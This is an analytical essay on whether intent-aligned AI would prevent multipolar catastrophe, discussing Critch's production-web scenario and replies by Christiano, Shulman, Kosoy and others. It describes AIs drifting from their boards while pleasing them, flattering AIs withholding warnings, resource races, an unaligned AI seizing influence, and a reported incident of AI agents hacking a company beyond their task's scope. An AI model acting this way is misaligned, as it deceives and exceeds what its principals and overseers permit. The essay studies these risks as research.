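# Is Intent-Aligned AI Enough to Prevent Catastrophe Among Competing AI Systems?

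## What are intent alignment and multipolar failure?

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants. The principal, or owner, is the person, firm or government on whose behalf the AI acts. People who fear that advanced AI could lead to human extinction mostly have in mind AIs that are not intent-aligned and pursue goals their makers never chose. Extinction could also result from multipolar failure, a catastrophe that arises from the interaction of several actors, none of whom sought it. In principle, this could happen even if every AI were trying to do what its principal wanted.

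Proponents of the sufficiency argument hold that intent alignment would still prevent catastrophes of this kind, roughly because AI owners also depend on the planet and their AIs would protect it for them. Critics reply that people have always raced each other, damaged shared resources and abandoned negotiations, all without misaligned AI. Much of the disagreement depends on what "intent alignment" and "multipolar failure" cover.

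### Trying to do what the owner wants

The definition of intent alignment comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had in mind something like a devoted human assistant. Suppose the assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted and was wrong only about the fruit. An aligned AI would also try to find out what H prefers, weighing the importance of the decision against the nuisance to H of being asked, and it could misjudge that too.

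"Aligned" therefore describes an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not realise that its operator would mind. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. An AI that runs a farm for its owner can be intent-aligned without knowing that its pumps will empty the aquifer. Any argument that intent alignment will keep the Earth habitable must therefore also assume that the AIs are competent enough to foresee such damage.

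The definition also mentions nobody except H. In the opening essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of an army. If the general invades a neighbouring country because the dictator intended it, Carlsmith does not count the AI as having gone rogue, though the people of that country would be unlikely to call it aligned with humanity.

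Some writers use "alignment" more broadly than Christiano does. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, allow for alignment with a human, an institution or humanity as a whole. They call AI technology that is powerful enough to transform the Earth unstoppably misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment. On that usage, AIs that together ended the human species would be misaligned however well each had served its owner, so the claim that alignment is sufficient would be true by definition. Whether alignment is sufficient is a substantive question only on Christiano's narrower meaning.

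Christiano described this narrow meaning as extremely imprecise, and thought "what H wants" was even harder to define than "trying". If H is a company, "what H wants" could refer to what its directors, shareholders or customers want. These people may also want things that conflict, such as a quick profit this year and breathable air in thirty years.

### Several owners, several AIs

A world is multipolar when several powerful actors or AI systems compete and none controls the rest. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not decide on it, such as smoke that drifts from one house's stove into the house next door. A commons is a shared resource that each use depletes, such as the hot-water tank in a block of flats. A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties like less than another they could have reached by acting together. If the front row stands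 up at a concert, the rows behind have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. They stay standing because anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

Nobody in these examples is malicious or badly informed. Critch and Krueger give carbon emissions as a larger-scale example, in which each country follows its own economic incentives and the danger comes from all the countries' emissions combined.

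Critch and Krueger describe how AI might enter such situations in terms of people delegating to AIs. They classify delegation by the number of humans, then the number of AIs. In single/single delegation, one person or institution delegates to one AI, as when a novelist uses an AI research assistant. A warehouse company with a fleet of robots is an example of single/multi delegation, several hospitals sharing one scheduling system are an example of multi/single, and rival investment funds, each with its own trading software, are an example of multi/multi. An institution counts as a single human stakeholder only if it is organised and united enough for an AI to treat it as one person, and they leave open how to tell whether it is.

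Christiano's definition has one A and one H, so it describes single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger doubt that a powerful AI would stay in that category for long. Outsiders will want to own or share control of it. Its creators may disagree about what to do with it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never discussed it. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do have a strong incentive to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. It is a fairly modest claim about incentives, since most profitable technologies have spread in the same way.

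Many AIs that each behave well do not necessarily add up to a safe world. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) argues that engineers might learn to build autonomous vehicles that drive safely, and solve most similar problems, but humanity might still die out from unforeseen externalities of AI systems in the aggregate.

Critch and Krueger give precedents for both success and failure in preventing collective harm. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to ban the production of CFCs, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. Neither case is conclusive. The crash shows that software serving separate owners can do collective harm,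 but the harm was financial and came nowhere near threatening humanity. The ozone treaty dealt with a real environmental threat, but it covered only one family of chemicals, and human diplomats had time to negotiate it. Critch and Krueger do not predict which precedent will be the better guide, and they argue for preparing in advance.

### The production web

In March 2021, Andrew Critch went further and wrote the catastrophe out as a story. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several versions of it, all about what he calls the production web.

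Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can let the software direct their staff and handle some conflict resolution. The tools spread through nearly every industry and replace some chief executives. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions begin to fall behind, which puts pressure on all the others to automate.

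The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with robotic manufacturers that can build almost anything, and together they need no outside supplies. One of these firms develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have no human workers left, and the former employees have retired with very generous packages. Goods and services have become abundant and cheap.

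Banks run by people are now too slow for these companies, so the companies settle their accounts in digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve humanity or merely appease it. The courts can't use antitrust policy to intervene, because it is based on consumer welfare and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but the machines don't, gradually run down until humans can no longer live on Earth.

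The ending relies on an argument that Critch and Krueger made the year before. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature and pressure, whereas engineers can already design machines to work under the ocean and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore be fatal to humans, and a machine economy that kept growing would probably cause one through its waste or its use of resources. But Critch and Krueger make this argument about systems that nobody has tried to make safe. Defenders of intent alignment dispute how far it applies to AIs whose owners need the same conditions to survive.

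Critch also tells other versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or become less important. In a much faster version, automated organisations start by earning a digital currency for brokering deals. Soon after the start of the second year, factories that build more factories are spreading across the Earth.

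The stories are meant to show what they have in common, which Critch calls a *robust agent-agnostic process*. Such a process tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people may lead at different moments. He adds that persuading the whole group to skip the restaurant can be easier than keeping one member away from it.

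Competitive pressure to produce plays the same role in the production web as the shared dinner plan does on the walk. Critch compares it to a control loop, like the feedback a thermostat uses to hold a room at its set temperature. Slower ways of producing lose business and disappear, while faster ones expand. The result is the same whether an automated bank replaces a human one or the human bank automates itself. If he is right, aligning or shutting down one AI or one company would not stop the process, because another would take over its role.

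Critch still thinks the character of individual agents matters. He considers it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction and to reduce competitive pressure. Some robust processes are also benign. For example, he endorses a proposal for market-like competition among providers of AI regulation, which he thinks could protect society.

The production web is weak evidence because it is a scenario, with no estimate of how fast careful firms would lose ground or how likely any step is. Although one reviewer of the post has made everyone he mentors in alignment study it, he criticized its assumption that the economy always adopts the most efficient option, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The post also describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters that only loosely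 amount to "maximizing production", so it is debatable whether these AIs were intent-aligned in the first place.

### What "enough" could mean

The question is whether intent-aligning every powerful AI with its principal would make this kind of process very unlikely to cause human extinction or leave Earth uninhabitable for people.

Multipolar failure excludes two kinds of bad outcome. One is a future in which people survive but live badly or unfairly. The other is deliberate destruction, as when a doomsday cult builds an AI to end the world and the AI obeys, because somebody intended that catastrophe.

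The sufficiency argument also depends on all the competing AIs being intent-aligned, and competition can undermine that condition. Keeping an AI aligned and overseen requires an actor to give up some speed, money or capability, a sacrifice researchers call the alignment tax. Under competition, some owners will be tempted to avoid it. If one of them releases an unaligned AI to get ahead and disaster follows, the argument has not strictly failed, because its condition no longer holds, but it offers no assurance against such a disaster.

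People who say that intent alignment is enough may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that it guarantees safety. The definition itself rules this out, since an intent-aligned AI can still overlook a fatal side effect or build an unaligned successor by mistake. Christiano never made this claim. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he repeated his definition and said he could imagine AI going poorly in other ways.

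A more careful claim is that intent alignment removes most of the risk. No single story can refute this, however coherent, because the claim is about how much the risk falls. But it also doesn't answer the question above. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction without alignment were 30 per cent and that alignment removed nine tenths of it. That would be a great improvement, but most people would not call the remaining 3 per cent chance of everyone dying very unlikely.

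Lastly, intent alignment might be enough in the sense that AIs could then solve the remaining problems themselves. Carlsmith comes close to this view. His standard differs somewhat from Christiano's because he defines a solution to the alignment problem by what people can safely get from superintelligent AIs, meaning AIs vastly better than humans at almost every cognitive task. Under heavy competition, he does not think such a solution is "enough on its own", but he thinks it would give people safe, superintelligent help with the remaining problems, including coordination between rivals and protection against other urgent threats to human survival. He claims only that people would have access to this help. They may choose not to use it, have too little power compared with less cautious rivals, or get it when the disaster is already under way.

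## Why might AIs that serve their owners be enough?

The people who defend the sufficiency argument have mostly done so in comment threads and interviews, and they leave some of the steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The owners of powerful AIs want to stay alive.
2. Their AIs foresee a catastrophe early enough to prevent it.
3. The AIs tell their owners, and the owners believe them.
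4. The owners can agree with each other on a remedy.
5. The owners can afford the remedy.
6. Someone can enforce the remedy against anyone who breaks it.

If all six hold, intent-aligned AIs will prevent the multipolar failures that would otherwise kill everyone.

This argument has six premises, so it can be weak even if each one looks safe. If each premise had a 95 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 74 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the premises aren't independent and better AI advisers would make several of them more likely at once. People might also survive even if a premise failed, for example because one very powerful country fixed the problem without anyone else's agreement, or because the danger turned out to be smaller than it looked. But the argument would then no longer give any reason to expect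 survival.

### Wanting to live and seeing the danger

Almost every owner wants to stay alive, but the argument also needs owners to want this enough to give up something else for it, which is less certain. Suppose ten governments each accept a 1 per cent risk of human extinction to get ahead of the others. If the risks are independent, the total risk is nearly 10 per cent, even though all ten governments want to survive. Each government's AI could report the odds honestly, help with the gamble anyway and still count as intent-aligned. The researcher Carl Shulman, one of the main defenders of the optimistic view, concedes that the United States and China "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks" even with aligned advisers, though he thinks they likely wouldn't.

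Preventing slow catastrophes requires owners to care about their grandchildren or humanity, not only themselves. An owner aged eighty, for example, will not personally suffer from a loss of atmospheric oxygen that takes a century.

The AIs must also be competent enough to see the catastrophe coming, and multipolar failures are harder to foresee than most accidents. An AI that runs one company would have to predict the combined effect of thousands of companies, without seeing most of their plans, before the damage became irreversible.

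A participant in the 2021 discussion of Critch's production web post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described a war that starts because AIs lack this foresight. Leaders hand military decisions to AIs that they wrongly believe to be extremely competent. The AIs make hair-trigger commitments and convince the leaders, in good faith, that this is the best strategy. Once something triggers the commitments, the fighting moves too fast for any human to stop it. At every step, both the leaders and the AIs think they are doing what is best for their own side.

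Shulman's main objection was that he didn't expect leaders to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be at least passable at forecasting the risk of doing so. The reply was that leaders might see their AIs do well in many other fields and wrongly infer that they would in this one too. Shulman's objection seems right for AIs that outperform people at nearly everything. It is less reassuring about earlier systems, which might be brilliant at logistics but poor at predicting how an enemy will react.

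### Delivering the warning

Christiano could not see why AIs that foresaw the disaster would keep quiet about it. He asked why an aligned chief executive in Critch's story wouldn't discuss the situation openly with the board. Even if no company were getting what it wanted, an aligned company should be happy to explain how it saw the situation and ask humans for help, because the outcome would be a catastrophe by the AIs' standards too. He allowed that the AIs, like the humans, might not see what was happening, which would be a failure of foresight, but he found it hard to say why they wouldn't see it.

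Critch answered that the boards would already have told their AIs to consult them less often, because the meetings slowed the company down. There is a separate dispute about whether an AI still serves its owner if it obeys such an instruction even when doing so leads to disaster. The exchange still shows that an AI can warn people only if they have left it a way to reach them.

At this step, Shulman wrote, it would be enough if alignment kept one's own AI from blatantly lying about the coming extermination of humanity. Such AIs would tell governments the likely result of conflict, or of letting some places become havens for unregulated AI. Shulman described that result as the deaths of the top leadership and everyone else in all countries.

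Leaders also have to believe the advice their AIs give them. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, by Wiblin and Harris (2024), Shulman discussed this problem on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He imagined a government asking ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and receiving a recommendation that strongly favours OpenAI. The government would have good reason to doubt it. Shulman proposed that the leaders of a country like the United States or China could use AIs that their own allies or subordinates had built, or at least audited. These leaders would not need to convince the public or the opposition before changing course.

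His main example was the COVID-19 pandemic, which he said did more than $10 trillion of damage. Experts had long known that a pandemic of this size was likely to come, and that coronaviruses were a leading candidate. By Shulman's reckoning, it would have been worth spending as much as $100 billion a year on prevention. So people had in fact received a warning, and they had mostly not acted on it. Shulman's case is that AI advisers would have changed this in several ways:

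- They could have shown China's top leaders, at the first signs of the outbreak, how badly it might damage the party's standing.
- Local officials, who may have played down bad news to protect their careers, could have followed the AI's advice and pointed to it if anyone blamed them.
- In the United States, an adviser could have told the president exactly which delays were holding up the vaccine, down to a committee that went home for the weekend before deciding.
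- If voters could see the same advice, a politician who ignored it would look much worse when things went wrong.

The example is a thought experiment, and Shulman could use hindsight to choose the worst decisions. It does identify a real difference between a report that nobody acts on and an adviser that explains to each official what to do next and how it serves that official's own interests. But it supports only the part of the sufficiency argument that says AI would warn leaders of danger. Preparing for a pandemic benefits a country even if its neighbours don't prepare, whereas a country that slows down its AI companies while its rivals speed up may end up worse off, however well informed its leaders are.

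Shulman also described ways the advice could fail to help. Societies might suppress AI's ability to improve their understanding because they dislike the results. Honest advice might become good enough only after people had made the early decisions that most needed it. Many people prefer news that flatters their side, and AI could supply far more elaborate propaganda for views that few human experts would defend. In an authoritarian state, the ruling party might train AIs to maximise some measure of loyalty, use them on its own future leaders and end up with rulers who believe the propaganda. His best guess was still that the technology would come out "hugely in favour of improved epistemology", meaning that people would mostly converge on the truth where there was one to find.

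If Shulman is wrong about that, disaster could still happen even with perfectly aligned AIs. An AI that tells its owner comforting lies because the owner asked for them is doing what the owner wants, at least in one sense.

### Agreeing on a remedy and enforcing it

Informed owners can still fail to agree, just as people at a concert can stay standing when they all know they would see just as well if everyone sat down. In Critch's scenario, every board wishes the other boards would slow down, but neither the boards nor their AIs reach an agreement to do so. He pointed to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

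Shulman thought it mattered a lot how many parties had to agree. In Critch's story, a whole economy of companies would need to agree, but governments have authority over companies, and only a few governments matter. In 2021 Shulman put economic output at more than $20 trillion for the United States alone, over $40 trillion for the United States together with its NATO allies and Japan, and more than $14 trillion for China. These two blocs made up about two fifths of a world economy of some $130 trillion, and he thought the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

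These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Shulman inferred that a handful of actors could force a slowdown. They were few enough to bargain with each other and had the wealth to bear a heavy alignment tax while staying ahead of everyone else. He expected them to act from something more like the fear of nuclear war than concern about climate change.

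Others in the discussion argued that the AIs could work out the bargain themselves. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, first laid out Critch's position as she understood it. In that account, the alignment tax will make AIs that cannot cooperate either go out of business or drift away from alignment. AIs designed to cooperate could make deals to stay aligned, so Critch's position would imply that researchers should learn to design cooperative AI.

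Kosoy thought that this had merit but overlooked a shortcut. If people know how to align an AI with one owner, they can ask that AI to design cooperative ones. Uncooperative AIs would also have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. She claimed only that the problem of cooperation plausibly reduces to "just" aligning each AI with its owner, and she called for more research.

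Another commenter applied the same idea to Critch's companies. Several automated chief executives would independently notice where the world was heading. Each would take the problem to its board with a proposed coordination scheme, then approach the other companies, many of which would already be looking for one. The commenter asked why aligned AIs wouldn't develop the bargaining methods that Critch wanted human researchers to invent.

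This kind of delegation assumes that the first generation of AIs will still be able to cooperate when someone asks them to. Some researchers think that people can't safely leave the problem to the AIs and that human developers are better placed to coordinate at the start. Christiano himself agreed that an aligned system doesn't automatically bargain successfully. Kosoy and the other commenter show that aligned AIs would have both the motive and the opportunity to look for a bargain, but not that one always exists or that the AIs would find it in time.

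An agreement also has to be enforced against people who want to break it. Within a country, Shulman expected aligned advisers to help the government identify and suppress any attempt by an AI company, or its products, to overthrow it. Between countries, he relied on the strongest powers' ability to coerce the rest. He said a few governments could no longer enforce an agreement if AI allowed tiny firms and countries to match the superpowers in AI capabilities or weapons of mass destruction before the leading powers could block it. Every small actor would then have to keep the agreement voluntarily, and a single defector might cause the catastrophe.

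In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman added that a ban on military AI would resemble a ban on nuclear weapons, because it would require a system in which any attempt to break the arrangement "is itself stopped". He thought such a ban could have an advantage over earlier treaties because an AI could be more transparent than a human, so rival governments might be able to inspect one and verify to each other how it works. Similarly, in the forecast *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new one, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between their countries. Nobody has yet built such a system or tested it against a government that wanted to cheat.

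### Paying for food and oxygen

In the production web story, the machines keep getting what they need, including new factories and electricity. Christiano would expect aligned AIs to put the same effort into securing food or oxygen if people were desperately short of them. For his second question, he asked Critch to explain concretely what it would look like for the AIs to fail at this.

AIs that serve their owners might be enough because competition rewards companies for producing a lot, not for valuing production above everything else. It also doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. An aligned company would automate fully, trade with other automated companies and run at close to maximum efficiency, then use its wealth as its shareholders wished. People already live roughly this way. Competition pushes a plumber to work hard to keep her customers, but she spends what she earns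 on her children.

Christiano could think of two explanations for a company that no longer benefited people. Its aligned chief executive might have handed over to an unaligned one, which would be an ordinary alignment failure. Or the company might have had to neglect people in order to survive. He asked what such a company would give up by continuing to serve people, and why it couldn't keep accumulating resources in much the same way while letting shareholders decide how to use them. He thought that preserving what people value would require giving up very little, and he supported this with a calculation about savings rates. If he is wrong and it requires giving up a lot, owners who do so will lose ground to owners who don't, and competition will push companies to neglect people, as in Critch's story.

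His question is more persuasive about food than about oxygen. A company can grow food for its own shareholders and charge anyone else who wants some. But everyone shares the same air, so a company that pays to keep it breathable also protects its competitors' owners, who pay nothing. The total cost may be tiny compared with the world's wealth and still be more than any one company wants to pay alone. In that case, whether the owners can afford to protect the air depends on whether they have agreed to share the cost.

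Kosoy raised the further difficulty that aligned AIs may have to compete with unaligned ones that somebody has already released. Alignment would then have to involve no loss of capability, and she suspected that avoiding any loss at all was impossible. If so, the aligned AIs would need a significant head start. The argument that intent alignment is enough assumes there are no such competitors, which is only safe if somebody keeps unaligned AIs from competing.

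### Stealing the strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considered a contest between aligned AIs and an unaligned AI that tries to gain influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that whatever strategy the unaligned AI uses, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain the group a similar amount of flexible influence, which people can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

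The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then make any opening move and follow that same strategy from there, so both players would be certain to win. That is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't show how the first player should play.

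Suppose people with aligned AIs hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds the other 1 per cent. If people can use their resources as effectively as the unaligned AI uses its own, they should still hold about 99 per cent of the influence much later. Aligned AIs make this plausible, because without them people could not carry out strategies that only a superhuman planner could devise.

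Christiano offered this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and he listed ways it could be false. Unaligned AIs may care more about the distant future than people do, which could give them a one-time advantage in shaping it. People may neither understand nor care about the long term, and AI may give them new opportunities to ruin it. He was particularly concerned that people would give their resources to some unaligned AI "that seemed like a good idea at the time". Even after researchers learned to align AI, plenty of people might not bother, and whatever values their AIs ended up with would gain a larger share of the future.

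Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued that an AI that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes. He thought it would therefore do worse than an AI that plans without such limits, especially when unaligned AIs are around to exploit the mistakes. For example, users might reject a subtle strategy because they can't understand it, and so fail to copy it from a competitor. Christiano replied that he had in mind AIs with instructions more like "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than "start a car company". Wei Dai suspected him of switching between narrow instructions to show that the AI was safe and broad ones to show that it could compete. Christiano said he would be surprised if that hid an important problem, and they did not settle the disagreement. The same difficulty affects every version of the sufficiency argument, since an AI that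 obeys narrow instructions may have little room to save its owner from a danger that the owner hasn't noticed.

Some strategies also work only for whoever moves first. If a rogue AI can kill nearly everyone in a single strike that nobody can block, no one will be left to copy its strategy. Humanity could in principle strike first, but only if it knew that the rogue AI existed.

For extinction, the largest gap in the strategy-stealing argument is that humans could keep their influence without surviving. Wei Dai noticed that people, himself included, used "strategy-stealing assumption" both for the claim that humans can keep their influence and for the stronger claim that this would lead to a good enough outcome. A human coalition could hold 99 per cent of the world's wealth and still die if the owner of the other 1 per cent made the air unbreathable. Strategy-stealing therefore supports the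 premise that careful owners can protect the planet without falling behind, but gives much less support to the premise that they can stop others from wrecking it.

### Which premises are matters of fact?

Only the claim that AIs would warn their owners is mainly conceptual. If an AI knew its owner was about to die and could easily say so, but kept quiet, it would not be trying to do what its owner wanted, unless the owner had asked not to know. An intent-aligned AI would therefore warn its owner almost by definition. Whether the AI would be competent enough to notice the danger and whether the owner would believe the warning are empirical questions.

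The other premises are mostly empirical too. How much risk owners will accept depends on the particular people in charge of governments and companies. The cost of keeping the Earth habitable is a question for engineers and economists, though it matters only relative to what rivals save by not paying it. Enforcement depends on how many actors can build something dangerous and how easily others can detect them, and both could change quickly as the technology spreads.

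The premise that owners can agree is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Theory can identify the conditions under which well-informed parties fail to make a deal that would benefit them all, but we need evidence to judge whether the owners of powerful AIs will face those conditions.

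## Were the AIs in the failure stories really serving their owners?

The production web story describes a way for the sufficiency argument to fail only if its AIs were aligned. If they were misaligned, the story shows only that misaligned AIs are dangerous, which both sides accept. Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether the AIs were aligned, and most of their disagreement concerns the automated chief executive that runs a company in the web.

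### The automated chief executive

At first, the AI chief executive meets its board regularly for what Critch calls alignment check-ins, and the directors' comments keep its decisions closer to their wishes. Then the board realises that the meetings are slowing the company down, and it tells the AI to act more and more often without checking in. The AI may warn that its individual decisions will fit the directors' wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. The same thing happens at rival companies.

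Critch describes this AI as highly aligned with its board. It follows the instruction to go faster, and the board is happy with each decision, given what competitors are doing. The AI hasn't made a deal with the other companies to slow down, but Critch doesn't think alignment automatically makes an AI successful at bargaining. He does accept that the company as a whole becomes less aligned with human values. By the time food and oxygen run short, each board has approved every step its own company took, while wishing the other boards would hold back.

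Christiano considered this AI a central case of misalignment because it keeps its owner happy from one decision to the next while drifting further from what the owner really wants. He would expect exactly this if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing machine-learning systems in charge. He compared the AI to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back when you ask. That person isn't on your side if you can prevent this only by checking on him every day. Christiano also considered an AI misaligned if it does good things only when its owner can check and understands that its actions will lead to the owner's death.

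Another participant suspected that Christiano and Critch had different ideas of how much work a check-in would be. An AI that skips its check-ins starts out only slightly misaligned if one small team can correct it in a couple of days, but if the correction takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, it was never close to what the board wanted. The participant guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AIs became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still take more time than a company in a race could spare.

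### A warning or silence

Both readings fit the story because Critch leaves open how much the AI knew and how much it told the board.

Suppose the AI tells the directors everything, including that it will make worse decisions without the meetings, that rival boards are doing the same, and that if this continues, the directors and their families will probably die. The directors understand this and order the AI to proceed, because they expect their rivals to carry on regardless. This AI is aligned by Christiano's definition, because its owner has decided with full information. The boards have failed to agree, so this version does count against the argument that intent alignment is sufficient.

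But this is a much stronger warning than the one in Critch's account, where the AI mentions only a worse fit with the board's wishes. Directors who accept slightly worse decisions haven't agreed to die. Their permission may also no longer apply when circumstances change. An employee whose boss has told her not to call about routine matters will still call if the warehouse is on fire. Suppose the AI learns, five years after its last meeting, that the air is becoming unbreathable. The old instruction to work without check-ins doesn't require it to keep this to itself. An AI that was trying to do what its board wanted would interrupt, and the company would not lose its place in the market over a five-minute call.

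Now suppose the AI never warns anyone. If it didn't foresee the disaster, it was incompetent but may still have been aligned, like the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. If it foresaw the disaster and chose to say nothing, Christiano's verdict seems right.

An AI that stays silent because its customers prefer it that way is harder to judge. Tom Davidson tried to construct such a case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on how people might lose power to AI little by little. In his scenario, people dislike hard truths in the short term, even when the truth would serve them better in the long term, so companies sell AIs that flatter. Companies may also stop offering truthful AI on some topics because it makes them look bad, then persuade themselves that their products are honest. When a catastrophe approaches, nobody hears about it, including the people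 who own the AI companies.

This AI gives its users what they choose to buy and withholds what they need to know to stay alive. It is aligned if "what the owner wants" means the product the owner prefers today, but not if it means what the owner would want after learning the facts. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still doubted it was a large risk. AIs will have to be truthful wherever users can check their answers, and that truthfulness might well carry over to other questions. AI companies could also keep truthful models for internal use, and their employees would have strong reasons to want them.

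### Almost aligned

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, because he expected researchers to find ways to make AIs more aligned but never perfectly aligned. In his view, the chief executive starts out highly aligned and becomes slightly less so each time the board cancels a meeting.

He also considered it very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. However many times you multiply 1 by itself, the answer is 1. But if you multiply together a million copies of 0.9999, you get

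0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Suppose, for example, that 0.9999 is the chance that any one of the AI's decisions is safe. On average, 100 of its next million decisions will be unsafe, and the chance that all of them are safe is practically zero.

The calculation is correct, but it gives the chance of survival only if the decisions fail independently, a single failure is fatal and nobody can undo it. Errors don't multiply in this way in several situations:

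- The company may catch its mistakes. If it reverses all but one in 10,000 of its unsafe decisions, a million decisions will leave an average of 0.01 lasting mistakes, and the chance of having none is about 99 per cent.
- Mistakes may come together. If a million copies of an AI answer the same question and always give the same answer, the chance that all of them are right is 99.99 per cent, the same as for one copy. The drawback is that when one copy is wrong, no other copy is left to notice.
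- The number may measure quality instead of probability. If the board gets 99.99 per cent of the value it hoped for from each decision, and the values simply add up, it also gets 99.99 per cent of the total.
- An AI that is nearly aligned may help its owners to correct its remaining faults, so that errors shrink over time. Critch mentioned this possibility but doubted that it would work for AIs that started far from perfect.

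Errors do build up when each step starts from the last one's result, as when an AI designs its own successor. If each generation preserved 99.99 per cent of the previous one's alignment, about 99 per cent would remain after 100 generations and only about 37 per cent after 10,000. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives other reasons to worry about rare failures. People may use one system millions of times, an AI that copies itself can spread a single fault to many others, and competition may favour AIs whose faults help them to persist. He concludes that making each failure rare does not solve the problem in practice, which is a weaker claim than Critch's number implies but easier to defend.

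Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought it was too messy to capture in a single number. But he considered the AIs in the story very misaligned on any scale, because they could have done something much better for their owners, knew this, and didn't care. He thought the story was risky exactly to the extent that they were misaligned.

A commenter offered a cleaner example of almost-aligned AIs causing a disaster. Two AIs each have goals that are nine tenths human values and one tenth control of resources. They have been trained to settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The only equilibrium is a ruthless struggle for resources that makes the Earth uninhabitable. Together the AIs destroy what they both mostly value, even though each looks almost aligned on its own.

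The same commenter suggested that an AI would not settle into that struggle if it planned by predicting what its owner would approve of after thinking it over with help. No owner would approve of the result. This seems right if both AIs work that way and can rely on each other. If only one works that way, its owner might still approve of fighting as the lesser evil.

### Judging an AI by how things turned out

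Kosoy also thought that the AIs in Critch's stories were not aligned with their users. Critch asked whether she had found a particular decision that a well-aligned AI would not have made, or was inferring the misalignment from the bad ending.

Großmann argues that outcomes alone cannot show that an AI was misaligned. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Given the intentions and knowledge of the time, people could reasonably have called the AI aligned. If transformers contributed to severe harm decades later, anyone who judged only by consequences would have to change that verdict, and it is unclear how long they should wait before making it final. Großmann wants to judge AIs against a target fixed in advance. He compares this to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known beforehand.

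He also gives a real case in which the AIs' behaviour would count as misaligned even if their attack had failed. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described this as a "misalignment incident". The agents had recognised that the attack went beyond the intended scope of their task, but they carried on. One of them reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

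The sufficiency argument needs a target for alignment that is fixed in advance. If every catastrophe counts as proof that some AI was misaligned, the claim that alignment is enough becomes true by definition, as it does on Critch and Krueger's broader usage, and predicts nothing. It would not reassure a government whose engineers had called its AIs aligned, because a disaster would just mean the engineers had been wrong. Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting an AI as aligned whenever it has obeyed its latest instruction. Almost any disaster is then compatible with alignment, and the claim that alignment isn't enough becomes trivial.

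Christiano's verdict on the chief executive mostly avoids this problem because he relied on what the AI understood when it acted, not only on how the story ended. But he had to assume some of what the AI understood because, as he pointed out, Critch describes few of the AIs' concrete decisions.

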